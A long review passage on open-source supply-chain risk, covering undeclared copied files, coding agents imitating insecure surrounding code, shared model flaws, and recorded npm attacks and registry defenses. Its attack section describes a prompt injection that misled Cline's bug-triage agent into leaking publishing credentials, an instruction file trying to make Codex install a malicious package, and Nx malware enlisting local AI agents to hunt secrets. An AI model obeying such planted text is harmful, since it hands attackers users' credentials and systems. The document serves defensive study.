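A package can contain another package's code without listing it as a dependency. In the invented example, suppose the author of Calendar needs one rounding function and copies the file from Rounding 1.2.0 instead of installing the package. The registry then has no record linking the two packages. If the file has a flaw and Rounding 1.2.1 repairs it, Shop can get the repaired file through Currency but keeps the flawed one through Calendar. A tool that only compares Shop's list of dependencies with known vulnerabilities won't detect the flawed copy.

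The same flaw can also appear in two places without anyone copying a file. A coding agent may imitate insecure code it reads in the project it is working on, or a model may make the same mistake in unrelated projects.

### Copied files

*File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) measured copying with World of Code, a research archive that links files to the commits and projects containing them. In a random 0.1 percent of the archive's commits, it found 690,500 cases of a file whose exact contents had already appeared in another project. A language model sorted the cases by type and classed 29 percent as coincidences, such as files that the same tool had generated in both projects.

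Much of the rest was images, settings, project templates and course exercises, where a security flaw matters less. About 7 percent of the cases were vendoring, which means copying an outside library into a project's own folders.

Developers rarely wrote down where a file came from. They recorded an origin that a maintainer could follow in only 4.3 percent of the cases, and also recorded a version in 2.0 percent. Leaving out the coincidences, which have no origin to record, raises the first figure only to about 5.5 percent. For vendored libraries, the shares were 10.5 and 2.3 percent. A maintainer who doesn't know the version can't easily tell whether a published warning applies.

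The copied contents were already 155 days old in the median case and more than a year old in 38.5 percent of cases. He, Mockus and colleagues call such copies stale, which goes a little too far, because the original file may not have changed in that time.

The evidence on security is stronger. The researchers took files with known vulnerabilities and public fixes, and searched the whole archive for copies of the vulnerable versions. They found 17,314 commits that made such copies, 88 percent of them by vendoring. Of the cases with a severity rating, 80 percent were rated high or critical.

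In 47 percent of cases, the project later adopted the exact repaired file. In 84 percent, the project changed the vulnerable file in some way, though not necessarily to fix the flaw. The true repair rate is probably between these figures. Where dates were available, the median delay between the original fix and the change to the copy was 640 days, excluding copies that were never changed.

One of the slowest cases was PointCloudLibrary, which kept a vulnerable function copied from the compression library zlib for almost nine years after the flaw became known. The maintainers of GDAL, a library for map data, updated their copy of an image library three days after its developers fixed a vulnerability, but the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL. Their dependency records list GDAL but not the image library inside it.

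Copies can also be hard to replace. Among the vendored copies for which developers gave a reason, about 70 percent existed because the original was broken, slow to change or otherwise unsuitable. Some of these copies contain local fixes that a maintainer would lose by pasting in the newest version.

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that several programs for running AI models on servers received data in the same unsafe way. Lumelsky's employer, the security company Oligo, found the flaw and traced part of its spread to copied files, one of which began with a note naming the project it came from. Meta fixed its program in October 2024, NVIDIA in May 2025 and Modular in June 2025. Two other projects still had no complete fix in November 2025.

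It is less clear how common this is inside registries. He, Mockus and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 6,292 npm packages containing another package without declaring it. Of these, 207 had vulnerabilities that npm's checking tool could not detect. Those numbers are small for npm, so its recorded dependencies probably still carry far more known vulnerabilities than undeclared copies do.

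None of this research measures whether agents copy files more often than people do. The World of Code search finds only files with identical contents, so if an agent reads a flawed file and writes its own version with different names, the search misses that version.

### Agents that imitate the code around them

Agents usually read some of a project's code before adding to it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, tests whether agents repeat flaws from that code in what they write. The researchers gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

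The first group had 96 tasks, covering 24 web applications in four programming languages each. The agent wrote the server side of a new application in a folder next to up to five finished applications that the new one did not need. In one version, these neighbors had the kinds of flaws that the new application could also have. In a second version, the researchers had repaired the flaws, and in a third there were no neighbors. An attempt succeeded if the application worked and withstood the test attacks.

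The second group used 20 places in five real C/C++ projects that had once contained a memory-safety vulnerability. The researchers removed the code at each place and asked the agent to rewrite it from a description that did not mention the danger. Each place gave two tasks, one where similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary protection and one where it did not. An attempt succeeded if the project still built and an input known to trigger the old vulnerability did not crash it.

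| | Web applications | C/C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same three, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Attempts per agent in each condition | 288 | 100 |
| Insecure surroundings compared with none | −3.4 points | Not tested |
| Secure surroundings compared with none | +4.4 points | Not tested |
| Average gap between secure and insecure | 7.8 points | 35.4 points |
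| Largest gap (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 12.5 points | 49.0 points |

All changes are in percentage points of the success rate. The C/C++ figure of 35.4 combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones, so it should be compared with 7.8, not 3.4. The C/C++ tasks have no neutral baseline because the agents could not do them without surrounding code.

A drop of 3.4 points is about 10 attempts in 288, which could be chance for any single agent. The drop is more convincing because all three agents did worse. When the researchers also told the agents to follow the existing style, five insecure neighbors worsened the results more than one did.

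The C/C++ gap is too large to dismiss in this way. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 percent of attempts when the surrounding code was secure and 42 percent when it was insecure. Even the least affected agent had a gap of 25 percentage points. But the test conditions favored imitation. Of 804 past vulnerabilities fixed by changing a single function, 253 had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers checked about 50 of these by hand and kept 20. At that rate, only about one in eight of the 804 would have qualified.

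The agents seem to imitate particular patterns rather than become careless in a bad project. The effects were small and inconsistent when the neighboring code contained only kinds of flaws that could not occur in the new application.

### What instructions and review can change

Telling an agent to follow the project's existing style, a common request, made it more sensitive to both good and bad examples. For GLM 5.3, the harm from insecure surrounding code doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C/C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code rose to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the agent.

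Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the C/C++ gap for every agent, as did a general request to follow good security practice, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained under these two instructions. With the general request, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time when the surrounding code was secure and 68 percent of the time when it was insecure. In the web tasks, secure surrounding code helped less under the warning than under the instruction to follow its style, apparently because the agents relied less on all the existing code, including the good parts.

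Sun and colleagues then asked the agents whether some of the flawed C/C++ code they had written contained any bugs. GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra identified the specific flaw in 69.9 percent of cases on average. Agents rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9 percent, and the other three never did.

A separate review step therefore looks worthwhile, even if the same agent does it. But the 69.9 percent figure doesn't show how useful the reviews would be in practice, because the researchers asked only about code they knew was flawed. An agent that also reports many imaginary bugs in good code would be less helpful.

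When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar, equally flawed code in the project in 76.5 percent of cases. These explanations agree with the experiment, though models don't always explain their own behavior accurately.

*SoK* (2025), an older study, gave a less worrying result. It tested six models by showing them either a flawed example or its repaired version. The flawed example raised the rate of repeated flaws by only 1.0 to 5.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test used short functions, so the models did not have to explore a project and work out how its parts fit together. Its result is closer to the ETH results for web applications than to those for C/C++.

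### Whether imitation makes code steadily worse

Sun and colleagues warn that once a project accepts flawed code, later agents can imitate that too, so the project may become less secure over time. This is an inference, since their experiments cover only one step of this process.

A rough calculation suggests that the decline would have a limit. Suppose each new piece of code imitates one earlier piece, chosen at random. Using GPT-5.6 Sol's C/C++ results, the new piece is secure 91 percent of the time if the earlier one was secure, and 42 percent of the time if it was not. The share of secure code, *x*, then settles where

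$$x = 0.91x + 0.42(1-x)$$

which gives about 0.82. A project that began with entirely secure code would get worse, but one that began below 82 percent would improve. The exact number means little, because the tasks came from unusually risky places. The limit could also be much lower if several bad examples together influence an agent more than one does. Still, imitation does not have to make a project worse forever, and repairing old flaws gives later agents better examples.

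The ETH study also concerns single code bases, not registries. It shows that a flaw can spread from one part of a project to another, which matters to dependents if the project is a package. An agent working on Currency could probably read Rounding's installed files and imitate them too, but the ETH researchers did not test this. The study's 35.4-point result can't be used to estimate how many packages a flaw would reach.

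### The same mistake in unrelated projects

If one model writes code for thousands of projects, it could repeat the same flaw in many of them. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such repetition in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers ran two automatic security scanners on 1,050 programs the models had written, mostly web applications, and scored how often each model repeated its flaws.

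| Programs compared | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Different programs with the same feature | 40.6% | 31.4–51.2% |
| The same request in different words | 24.5% | 12.0–35.5% |
| The same kind of application | 36.2% | 27.9–46.4% |
| Different kinds of application | 53.7% | 42.3–58.7% |

The four scores that Kordonsky and colleagues report are probably not on the same scale, so comparing them proves little. They emphasize that the score was higher across different kinds of application than within one kind, which they take as a sign that the flaws come from the model's general habits. But the lowest score was for rewording a single request, which ought to change the program least.

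Another of their tests is easier to interpret. They made a list of each model's recurring flaws and checked it against programs by the other models. A list from the wrong model covered about three quarters as many of the flaws as the right one did. Most of the repetition therefore seems to be common to all six models, and a smaller part is specific to each. (The scanners make mistakes too. In a manual check, 82 percent of one scanner's findings and 74 percent of the other's were genuinely insecure code.)

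*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) supports the idea that different models share mistakes. Three models given identical requests for small automation programs produced largely the same vulnerabilities, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. Models share other errors too. In Churilov's test, all five models invented some of the same package names. Using a different company's agent may therefore do less to avoid common flaws than one might hope.

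There is much less evidence from real projects. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined public GitHub code attributed to AI tools. Some types of flaw appeared consistently within a programming language, whichever tool wrote the code, while others were specific to one tool. But two projects can have the same type of flaw for unrelated reasons, just as projects written by people can.

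Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Code in the Wild* that nearly identical insecure code recurs across unrelated projects because the projects used the same models. That would be the missing direct evidence, but their vulnerability analysis counts types of flaw, not matching pieces of code. They also had to guess which files an AI had written, using a detector that was right 72 percent of the time on a test set that was half human and half AI. Its published scores imply that it labeled about 29 percent of the human files as AI-written, which is more than the 25 percent of Java files it labeled as AI-written in real projects.

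The laboratory evidence that models repeat flaws is fairly good, but no one has measured how often this has put the same flaw into unrelated published packages. Researchers could find out by taking vulnerabilities already traced to a particular agent and searching that agent's other signed commits for similar code.

### A flaw from 2010

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that the shared mistakes most likely come from training data, because different models have the same weaknesses. That is an inference, but researchers at Leiden University have followed one flaw closely enough to make this explanation more plausible.

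*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traces a short piece of code for a simple web server, which can let outsiders read private files, back to 2010. The code spread through a code-sharing page, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and programming courses. Several people pointed out the problem over the years, but others tested the code and declared it safe. The tools normally used for this test hide the problem.

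The researchers searched GitHub for similar code, ran the programs in isolation and confirmed the flaw in 1,756 projects. The real number is higher, because their system could not start 3,908 of the suspected programs, and when they ran the 30 most popular of these by hand, 9 had the flaw.

They then asked eight chatbots to write such a server, ten times each. The flaw appeared in 76 of the 80 answers, and in 56 of 80 when they asked for secure code from the start. These chatbots included GPT-3.5 and are now several generations old, so current agents may do much better. The study found the same flaw in public code and later in the output of several models, as one would expect if the models had learned it from that code. But it doesn't show that a chatbot introduced the flaw into any of the 1,756 projects, and the flawed code was spreading long before chatbots could have helped.

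Maintainers can repair a flaw in a shared package once and pass the repair on through normal updates. Here there was no shared package, so the researchers had to contact projects separately. They sent full details and a proposed repair to 464 projects, and 63 fixed the flaw. The response was better among 31 very popular projects that they contacted privately, 13 of which fixed it. Some of the other maintainers had abandoned their projects, some used the server only for testing, and two thought the report was spam.

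## What recorded attacks show about spread

Counts of dependents and replays of npm's history can only estimate how far a bad release would spread. Past attacks provide a check on those estimates because bad code was actually published and installed. The table compares eight cases, all deliberate. Nobody seems to have traced a coding agent's accidental flaw through dependent packages in the same way.

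| Case | Available for | Packages and releases | Usual downloads, or users | Who noticed | An AI agent's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz, February–March 2024 | About 5 weeks | 1 package, 2 releases | No meaningful count | A developer at Microsoft, by chance | None established |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 hours | 8 packages, 19 releases | 6 million installs a week | Members of the community | The malware tried to use AI tools on victims' computers |
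| chalk, debug and 16 others, September 2025 | About 2 hours | 18 packages | Over 2.5 billion a week | Outside security researchers | None established |
| Shai-Hulud worm, September 2025 | Varied by package | 195 to over 500 packages | No reliable total | Outsiders, who notified GitHub | None established |
| Cline, February 2026 | 8 hours | 1 package, 1 release | About 90,000 a week | A monitoring company | Reportedly the attacker's way in |
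| axios, March 31, 2026 | About 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 package, 2 releases | About 100 million a week | Several security companies | None established |
| Mini Shai-Hulud worm, May 2026 | First releases noticed within 20 minutes | At least 169 packages, 373 releases | 12.7 million a week for one package | A researcher at a monitoring company | None established |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | About 11 hours | 1 extension, 2 versions | At most 5,000 users affected | Cursor | Stored agent records contained credentials |

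"None established" means that there is no good evidence of an agent's involvement. It doesn't mean that nobody involved used one.

Cline, itself a coding agent, is a borderline case. According to the project's own notice, GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the only unwanted thing the unauthorized release did was install OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that Cline's users had not asked for. The release contained no harmful code, so it wasn't malicious in the strict sense. It is still relevant because a stranger published it under the project's name, and harmful code would have spread the same way.

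### How long the releases were available

Most of these releases were online for only hours. In *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account of the attack on Nx, a tool for building large software projects, Strumpflohner reports four hours. Kurmi (2025), who works for the package-monitoring company StepSecurity, reports just over five in *s1ngularity*, but may simply have used a different start or end point.

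The compromised version of axios, a package that programs use to fetch data over the internet, was available for just over three hours, from about 00:21 to 03:40 UTC, according to Safety's *Axios NPM package has been compromised and is installing malware*. The altered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on October 29, 2026, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. The shorter time appears more typical, since *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found a median of 3.1 hours for releases published with stolen credentials.

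A release that disappears within hours usually misses projects that update slowly. Suppose an update bot checks a project once a day. There is only about a 14 percent chance that the check falls within a window as short as the one for axios. If it does, the bot proposes the update, but half of such merges take longer than about four hours, and by then the release is gone. (The proposal alone can do damage, because many projects automatically test a proposed update and have to install it first.)

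xz, a compression tool that comes with most Linux systems, was available for much longer. A co-maintainer who had spent about two years earning the project's trust put a backdoor into two releases, the first on February 24, 2024. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, came across it while investigating why logins on a test machine had become slow, and announced it on March 29.

After five weeks, the xz backdoor had still mainly reached testing and development versions of a few Linux distributions, complete systems that combine Linux with other software. Distributions usually test a new release for months before adding it to the versions that most servers run. If xz had been an npm package whose dependents accepted version ranges, every fresh installation during those five weeks could have received the backdoor.

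xz is probably also the best guide to a backdoor that an agent might plant. Most of the other releases did something as soon as they were on a computer, which gives monitoring tools something to detect. The xz backdoor sat inside code that appeared to work normally. So a quiet backdoor could last far longer than the hours in the table suggest, and a backdoor that nobody has found isn't in the table at all.

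### Quick to notice, slower to remove

Outsiders noticed most of the attacks, sometimes very quickly. The unauthorized Cline release came out at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. StepSecurity's monitoring detected it 14 minutes later, according to a report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline's maintainers didn't publish a corrected release until 11:23 a.m., and they marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later. Nearly all of the eight hours between the bad release and its deprecation came after StepSecurity had detected it.

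Several security companies that monitor npm detected the malicious axios releases, according to CSO Online's *Attackers trojanize Axios HTTP library in highest-impact npm supply chain attack* (2026). But the attacker also controlled the lead maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete a public report of the problem. A second maintainer tried to respond but lacked the permissions to revoke the account's access and had to ask npm's staff to remove the releases, as Safety describes.

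npm also looks for malicious releases itself. GitHub, which owns npm, scans every release and finds malicious code in hundreds of newly published packages a day. A person confirms each finding before npm acts, because even a 1 percent rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily.

The table is a biased sample because an attack that npm's scanner stops in the first few minutes rarely becomes famous. The well-known cases are mostly ones that got past the scanner, so they give a fair idea of how bad a malicious release can get, but not of what usually happens to one.

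### Comparing the attacks with estimates of reach

The chalk and debug case is a good test of the idea that a few people matter to a great many packages. One person, Josh Junon, maintained a set of 18 packages that included chalk, which colors text on a programmer's screen, and debug. Together, the 18 packages had more than 2.5 billion downloads a week, according to Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*.

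The 18 packages accounted for about 3 percent of all npm downloads, based on the 2024 rate of about 12 billion a day. He and colleagues estimated that a bad release of one of npm's 1,000 furthest-reaching packages would affect 1.93 percent of downloads on average. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the estimate is for a single package and includes downloads of its dependents, which the 3 percent leaves out unless they are among the 18. They are still close enough to suggest that the network studies' estimates of potential spread are about right.

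Counts of dependent packages overstate how far an attack spreads in the few hours that a malicious version is available. Datadog Security Labs counted 174,000 npm packages that depend on axios, roughly 5 percent of the registry, but many of the projects that use those packages were safe when axios was attacked. SANS, a security training organization, points out that the attack did not affect organizations whose lock files held axios at an earlier version, or whose build systems blocked automatic installation scripts.

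Gamage and colleagues found lock files in 89 percent of the established JavaScript projects they examined. If most of those projects install only the versions their lock file lists, a bad release that is available for three hours should miss the large majority of them. There seems to be no published count of how many projects installed the bad axios releases, so the attack supports the argument for lock files but doesn't show how large the benefit was.

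At the opposite extreme, the altered Claude Code extension reached only the people who installed it, because other software doesn't depend on an editor extension. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* puts the maximum at 5,000 users. The extension connects Anthropic's agent to the editor, but Anthropic did not publish the altered copy, and it never appeared in the public source from which Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions. A marketplace that distributes its own copies can therefore spread a bad release that exists nowhere else.

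### How worms differ

An ordinary malicious release spreads only to the computers that install it. A worm also uses what it finds on those computers to publish more malicious releases, with no further action by the attacker.

In the earlier example with invented packages, a malicious Rounding 1.2.1 could affect Calendar even though Calendar doesn't depend on Rounding. Calendar's author might sometimes help with Currency and install Rounding to run Currency's tests. If that person's computer stores credentials for publishing Calendar, a worm in Rounding can use them to publish a malicious release of Calendar. Everything that depends on Calendar is then exposed, and so is any other maintainer who installs it.

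The worm reaches new computers through dependency links and new packages through publishing rights. A count of Rounding's dependents covers only the links, so it is an upper limit for an ordinary malicious release but not for a worm. Zimmermann and colleagues' measure of how much each maintainer can publish comes closer, but it covers only one maintainer at a time. A full estimate would require data on which maintainers install which packages on computers that also hold publishing credentials, and registries don't record that.

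Shai-Hulud was the first large worm attack on npm. GitHub learned of it on September 14, 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that the company removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known signs of the malware. GitHub believes the worm could otherwise have caused an "endless stream of attacks". Nobody can test that claim, but a worm like this keeps spreading to new packages as long as maintainers keep installing infected ones.

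The size of that first wave is uncertain. Briefly gives 195 packages and more than 500 malicious releases, so GitHub may have meant releases when it wrote packages, or the lower figure may be an early count. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) reports more than 500 packages across three incidents that year, which supports the higher number. Another wave hit several hundred more packages in November 2025.

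In 2026 a campaign researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud spread in a similar way. It began in April with packages related to the software company SAP and had its largest wave in mid-May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On May 11 it reached TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious releases of 42 packages came out within six minutes.

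A researcher at StepSecurity noticed the attack within 20 minutes, according to TanStack, but all 84 malicious TanStack releases may well have been out by then. The next day, *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reported a total of at least 169 packages and 373 releases across npm and PyPI, based on two security companies' counts, which were still changing. If that total includes TanStack's packages, the wave had grown to about four times its size at TanStack in roughly a day.

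The jump to PyPI is the clearest evidence that dependency links alone can't explain the spread. An npm package doesn't normally list a Python package as a dependency, so a map of npm's dependency network would not have predicted the jump. A person or company that publishes to both registries can connect them.

Attackers can publish malicious packages without a maintainer's password by taking over a project's own release systems, the automated jobs that build and publish its packages. This happened to TanStack, which found no sign that anyone had stolen its npm credentials. Ten malicious releases of another package, OpenAPI React Query Codegen, followed on August 28, 2026. According to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), all ten carried valid provenance, a signed record of the source and build process behind a release.

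Attacks on many packages at once now account for almost all compromises of established npm packages. Santos-Grueiro reviewed npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 compromised established packages, with 4,229 malicious releases, across 33 incidents. Seventeen incidents were waves, meaning at least three packages whose first malicious releases followed one another within 72 hours. The other 16 involved one package each, so waves accounted for about 99 percent of the packages.

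A wave can also happen without a worm, as in the chalk and debug case, where an attacker took over one account and released bad versions of 18 packages by hand. In both kinds of attack, shared publishing rights connect the packages. The total of 1,654 is only about one in 2,000 packages on npm, so even the worms have so far stayed in a small part of the registry.

GitHub describes a pattern in the past year's attacks in which an attacker compromises one project, collects credentials and uses them to reach more maintainers as quickly as possible. If a coding agent installs a compromised release while it has permission to publish packages, a worm could use that access to keep spreading. No one has published a count of how often agents install packages while they have this permission.

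### Why download counts are a poor measure of victims

News reports often describe the size of an attack by the package's weekly downloads. That number is available immediately, while a count of victims takes weeks, if one is ever made. CSO Online called the attack on axios the "highest-impact" npm supply chain attack on record, given the package's roughly 100 million weekly downloads. But the packages in the chalk and debug attack had about 25 times as many weekly downloads.

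Download figures can be unreliable. HeroDevs' *The Axios Compromise* (2026) also puts axios at over 100 million downloads a week, but Datadog Security Labs gives "over 3 million". Both statements could technically be true, but the lower figure is probably a mistake.

A weekly total also covers far more time than a bad release stays online. A fairer starting point is the number of downloads the package would normally get while the bad release was online. The table shows this number, calculated as if downloads were spread evenly over the week.

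| Case | Usual downloads a week | Hours online | Usual downloads in that time | Closest thing to a count of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and 16 others | 2.5 billion | 2 | 30 million | No reliable count |
| axios | 100 million | 3.3 | 2 million | No reliable count |
| Nx | 6 million | 4 | 143,000 | 1,400 public repositories with stolen data |
| Cline | 90,000 | 8 | 4,300 | 4,000 downloads of the release |

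Even corrected download counts can greatly overstate an attack's spread. After the attack on Nx, stolen data appeared in more than 1,400 public GitHub repositories, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*. That is about one repository for every 100 downloads Nx would ordinarily get in the same four hours, or one for every 4,300 weekly installs.

The repositories are an imperfect count of victims, because some computers may have run the malicious code without any data appearing in public, and one person could account for several repositories. Still, the gap is so large that lock files, older versions and repeated automated builds must explain much of it. Security companies and mirrors also download new releases, including malicious ones, without running them.

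Cline appears to be different. The Hacker News (2026) cites StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads of the unauthorized release, almost exactly the number Cline usually gets in eight hours. Perhaps nearly everyone who installed Cline that morning got the bad release, which is plausible for a tool that people install directly in its newest version. Or StepSecurity may have calculated the figure from the usual rate, in which case the match doesn't show how many people got the bad release. Microsoft noticed a small increase in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of the downloads had an effect.

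A computer can also receive a bad release and suffer little or no harm. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact of the Cline release as low "despite high download counts", because OpenClaw is not malicious and the release did not start it. Bugs in the axios malware limited what it could do on Windows and Linux, according to Datadog Security Labs. In the Cursor case, the attacker could not have logged in to most affected computers, though the altered extension sent out some information about them.

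Download counts can also understate harm. One download on a company's build server may give an attacker credentials to systems with millions of customers. With a worm, one download by a maintainer of other packages can lead to malicious releases of those packages, whose downloads aren't included in the first package's total. The number of credentials people had to replace, or of computers that ran the code, would be a better measure of harm, but companies rarely publish either.

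A package's popularity therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how many people an agent's mistake would hurt. The Nx figures suggest that an estimate based on weekly downloads could be thousands of times too high for a malicious release that lasts four hours. If a flaw stayed in a package for a year, far more projects would have time to install it.

### What part agents have played

The best-documented role for an agent in these attacks is as an entry point for the attacker. Cline used an AI agent built on Claude to sort incoming bug reports. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown attacker reportedly misled that agent with text from outside and, through further steps, obtained the credentials to publish Cline. The agent had far more permissions than it needed to sort reports.

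The evidence for the agent's role is good but incomplete. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, had found the weakness and confirmed it on a copy of the project, and The Hacker News treats it as the way the attacker got in. Cline's advisory mentions only a compromised publishing credential. The attacker is still unknown, and no account from them has been published. The case still looks like a real example of prompt injection, though the agent didn't write or publish the bad release.

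The Cursor incident involved agents less directly. The attacker copied stored records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025, and found credentials in a small number of them. The attacker used those credentials to reach other systems and eventually the marketplace. Cursor reports that the records exposed API credentials, which let one program use another, for fewer than 0.01 percent of customers. The attack was possible because the agents had handled credentials and somebody had kept the records, and it did not require any agent to malfunction.

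There is a documented attempt to make a coding agent install a malicious package, but no well-documented large case. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, the company Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that tried to get OpenAI's Codex to install such a package. The attempt shows that someone considered agents worth misleading in this way, but not that a widely used project received the package.

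Agents very likely installed some of the bad releases in the table by accident. Given how many projects they work on, it would be surprising if none had installed axios during those three hours. But agents normally use the same installation command as people, so download totals don't show which installs were by agents.

No agent is known to have written the harmful code in any of the table's cases. People may have used agents to write some of it, but that would be hard to tell from the finished files. These cases also show no evidence that a model decided by itself to put a backdoor into a package. The documented harm from agent-written code consists of accidental flaws, such as those recorded in Georgia Tech's tracker.

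Once installed, the malicious releases in the Nx attack tried to get AI agents already on victims' computers, including Claude and Gemini, to help search for sensitive data. Kurmi called this the first documented case of malware using such tools. Strumpflohner confirms the attempt but doesn't say how much of the stolen data came from it, so it's unclear from the public figures whether the agents made the attack worse.

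## Where a bad release can be caught before installation

Most releases reach users through a few chokepoints, where so much software passes that one check protects many people. The main ones are registries, package managers and update bots. The maintainers of central packages are also a chokepoint, because their version rules affect what thousands of other projects install. Checks at these points work the same way whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code.

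### The registry

A check at the registry protects everyone who installs from it, including people who have never changed a security setting. npm used to scan releases after publishing them, but it now scans them first, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). A new release typically waits about five minutes, or 15 or more at busy times, before npm publishes it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

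The wait is a minor inconvenience for honest authors. False alarms are a bigger problem because npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day. Authors can appeal, and those whose legitimate software resembles malware must say so and explain the software's purpose in a separate file.

It's hard to judge how well the new scan works because npm has not published the share of malware it catches, its rate of false alarms or how long appeals take, according to OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* Scanning earlier doesn't help if the scanner fails to recognize harmful code, and some malware has got past npm's scanner before. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who had published eight malicious packages since August 2023.

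A registry can also check who is publishing. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials. The attackers published 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. For 20 of these releases, the attacker had only a publishing token, a credential that lets a program upload releases. npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, have a per-package setting that blocks publishing with such tokens. This setting would have stopped all 20 releases but not the other 21, because those attackers had taken over a maintainer's whole account.

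npm now has a partial defense against account takeovers. Since June 2026 it has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. The attacker in the axios case had changed the address on the lead maintainer's account. Under the new rule, that attacker would probably have had to wait three days or leave the address alone.

Since May 2026, maintainers have also been able to use staged publishing, which holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second form of authentication. This suits projects that use coding agents, because an agent without access to the second factor can prepare a release but can't publish it alone.

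### What provenance proves

The signed record known as provenance usually comes about like this:

1. An automated job, running on a service such as GitHub Actions, builds the package from the source code in the project's repository.
2. The service gives the job a digital identity that includes the name of the repository and the job's configuration file.
3. A signing system called Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity, and the job's signature covers the files it built.
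4. The registry publishes the signed record with the release, so that anyone can check it.

In the invented example, a valid record for Rounding 1.2.1 would show that a particular job in Rounding's repository had built the release's files. Someone who stole a maintainer's password and uploaded files from another computer couldn't produce that record.

The record doesn't show that the code is safe. If an agent's flawed change is merged into Rounding, the build job signs the result as it would sign good code. If an attacker takes over the job, it signs the attacker's release too. Santos-Grueiro found that attackers had published 119 malicious releases of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers, which are build jobs the projects had registered with the registry.

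The link between a package and its repository can also be weak. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that npm identified a trusted repository by its name rather than by its permanent ID. Bloom Security found the flaw, and GitHub fixed it on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

Missing provenance can still be a warning sign if a package's earlier releases had it. pnpm has an optional setting that refuses a release if its publication record is weaker than that of an earlier release. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, the setting flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. The packages behind the other 24 had never published provenance, so pnpm had nothing to compare. Such packages are common. In the larger npm review, only 17.5 percent of the 1,654 attacked packages had provenance or a trusted publisher before the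 attack. The attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the check by adding a record of their own, because pnpm checks whether a record exists but not whether it comes from the right repository.

The setting also blocks good releases. With it turned on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. In a sample of 997 recently updated packages, it failed for 76. Among the popular packages, 14 of the 16 failures were caused by one release, a security fix for an old version of semver that a maintainer had published by hand without provenance.

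### Evidence in five registries

The available evidence depends heavily on the registry. Santos-Grueiro examined 815 packages across five registries. The table shows the percentage of packages with the evidence on at least one release.

| Registry | Publisher | Source repository | Build record | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 100% | 86% | 43% | 100%, with npm's own key |
| PyPI (Python) | 40% | 87% | 40% | Only with a build record |
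| Maven Central (Java) | 100%, but only the project's registered name | 91% | None | 99%, with the publisher's key |
| crates.io (Rust) | 100% | 94% | 13%, unsigned | None, only a checksum |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | None | 63% | None | None, only a checksum |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. It can reveal that a file changed after the registry recorded it, but not who made the file. npm's own signature has a similar limit, because npm signs whatever it accepts. A Maven signature can show that the same key signed two releases, which is useful if the user already trusts that key. (Maven Central and RubyGems also serve some newer signatures separately, for 0.1 and 5.9 percent of the sampled releases.)

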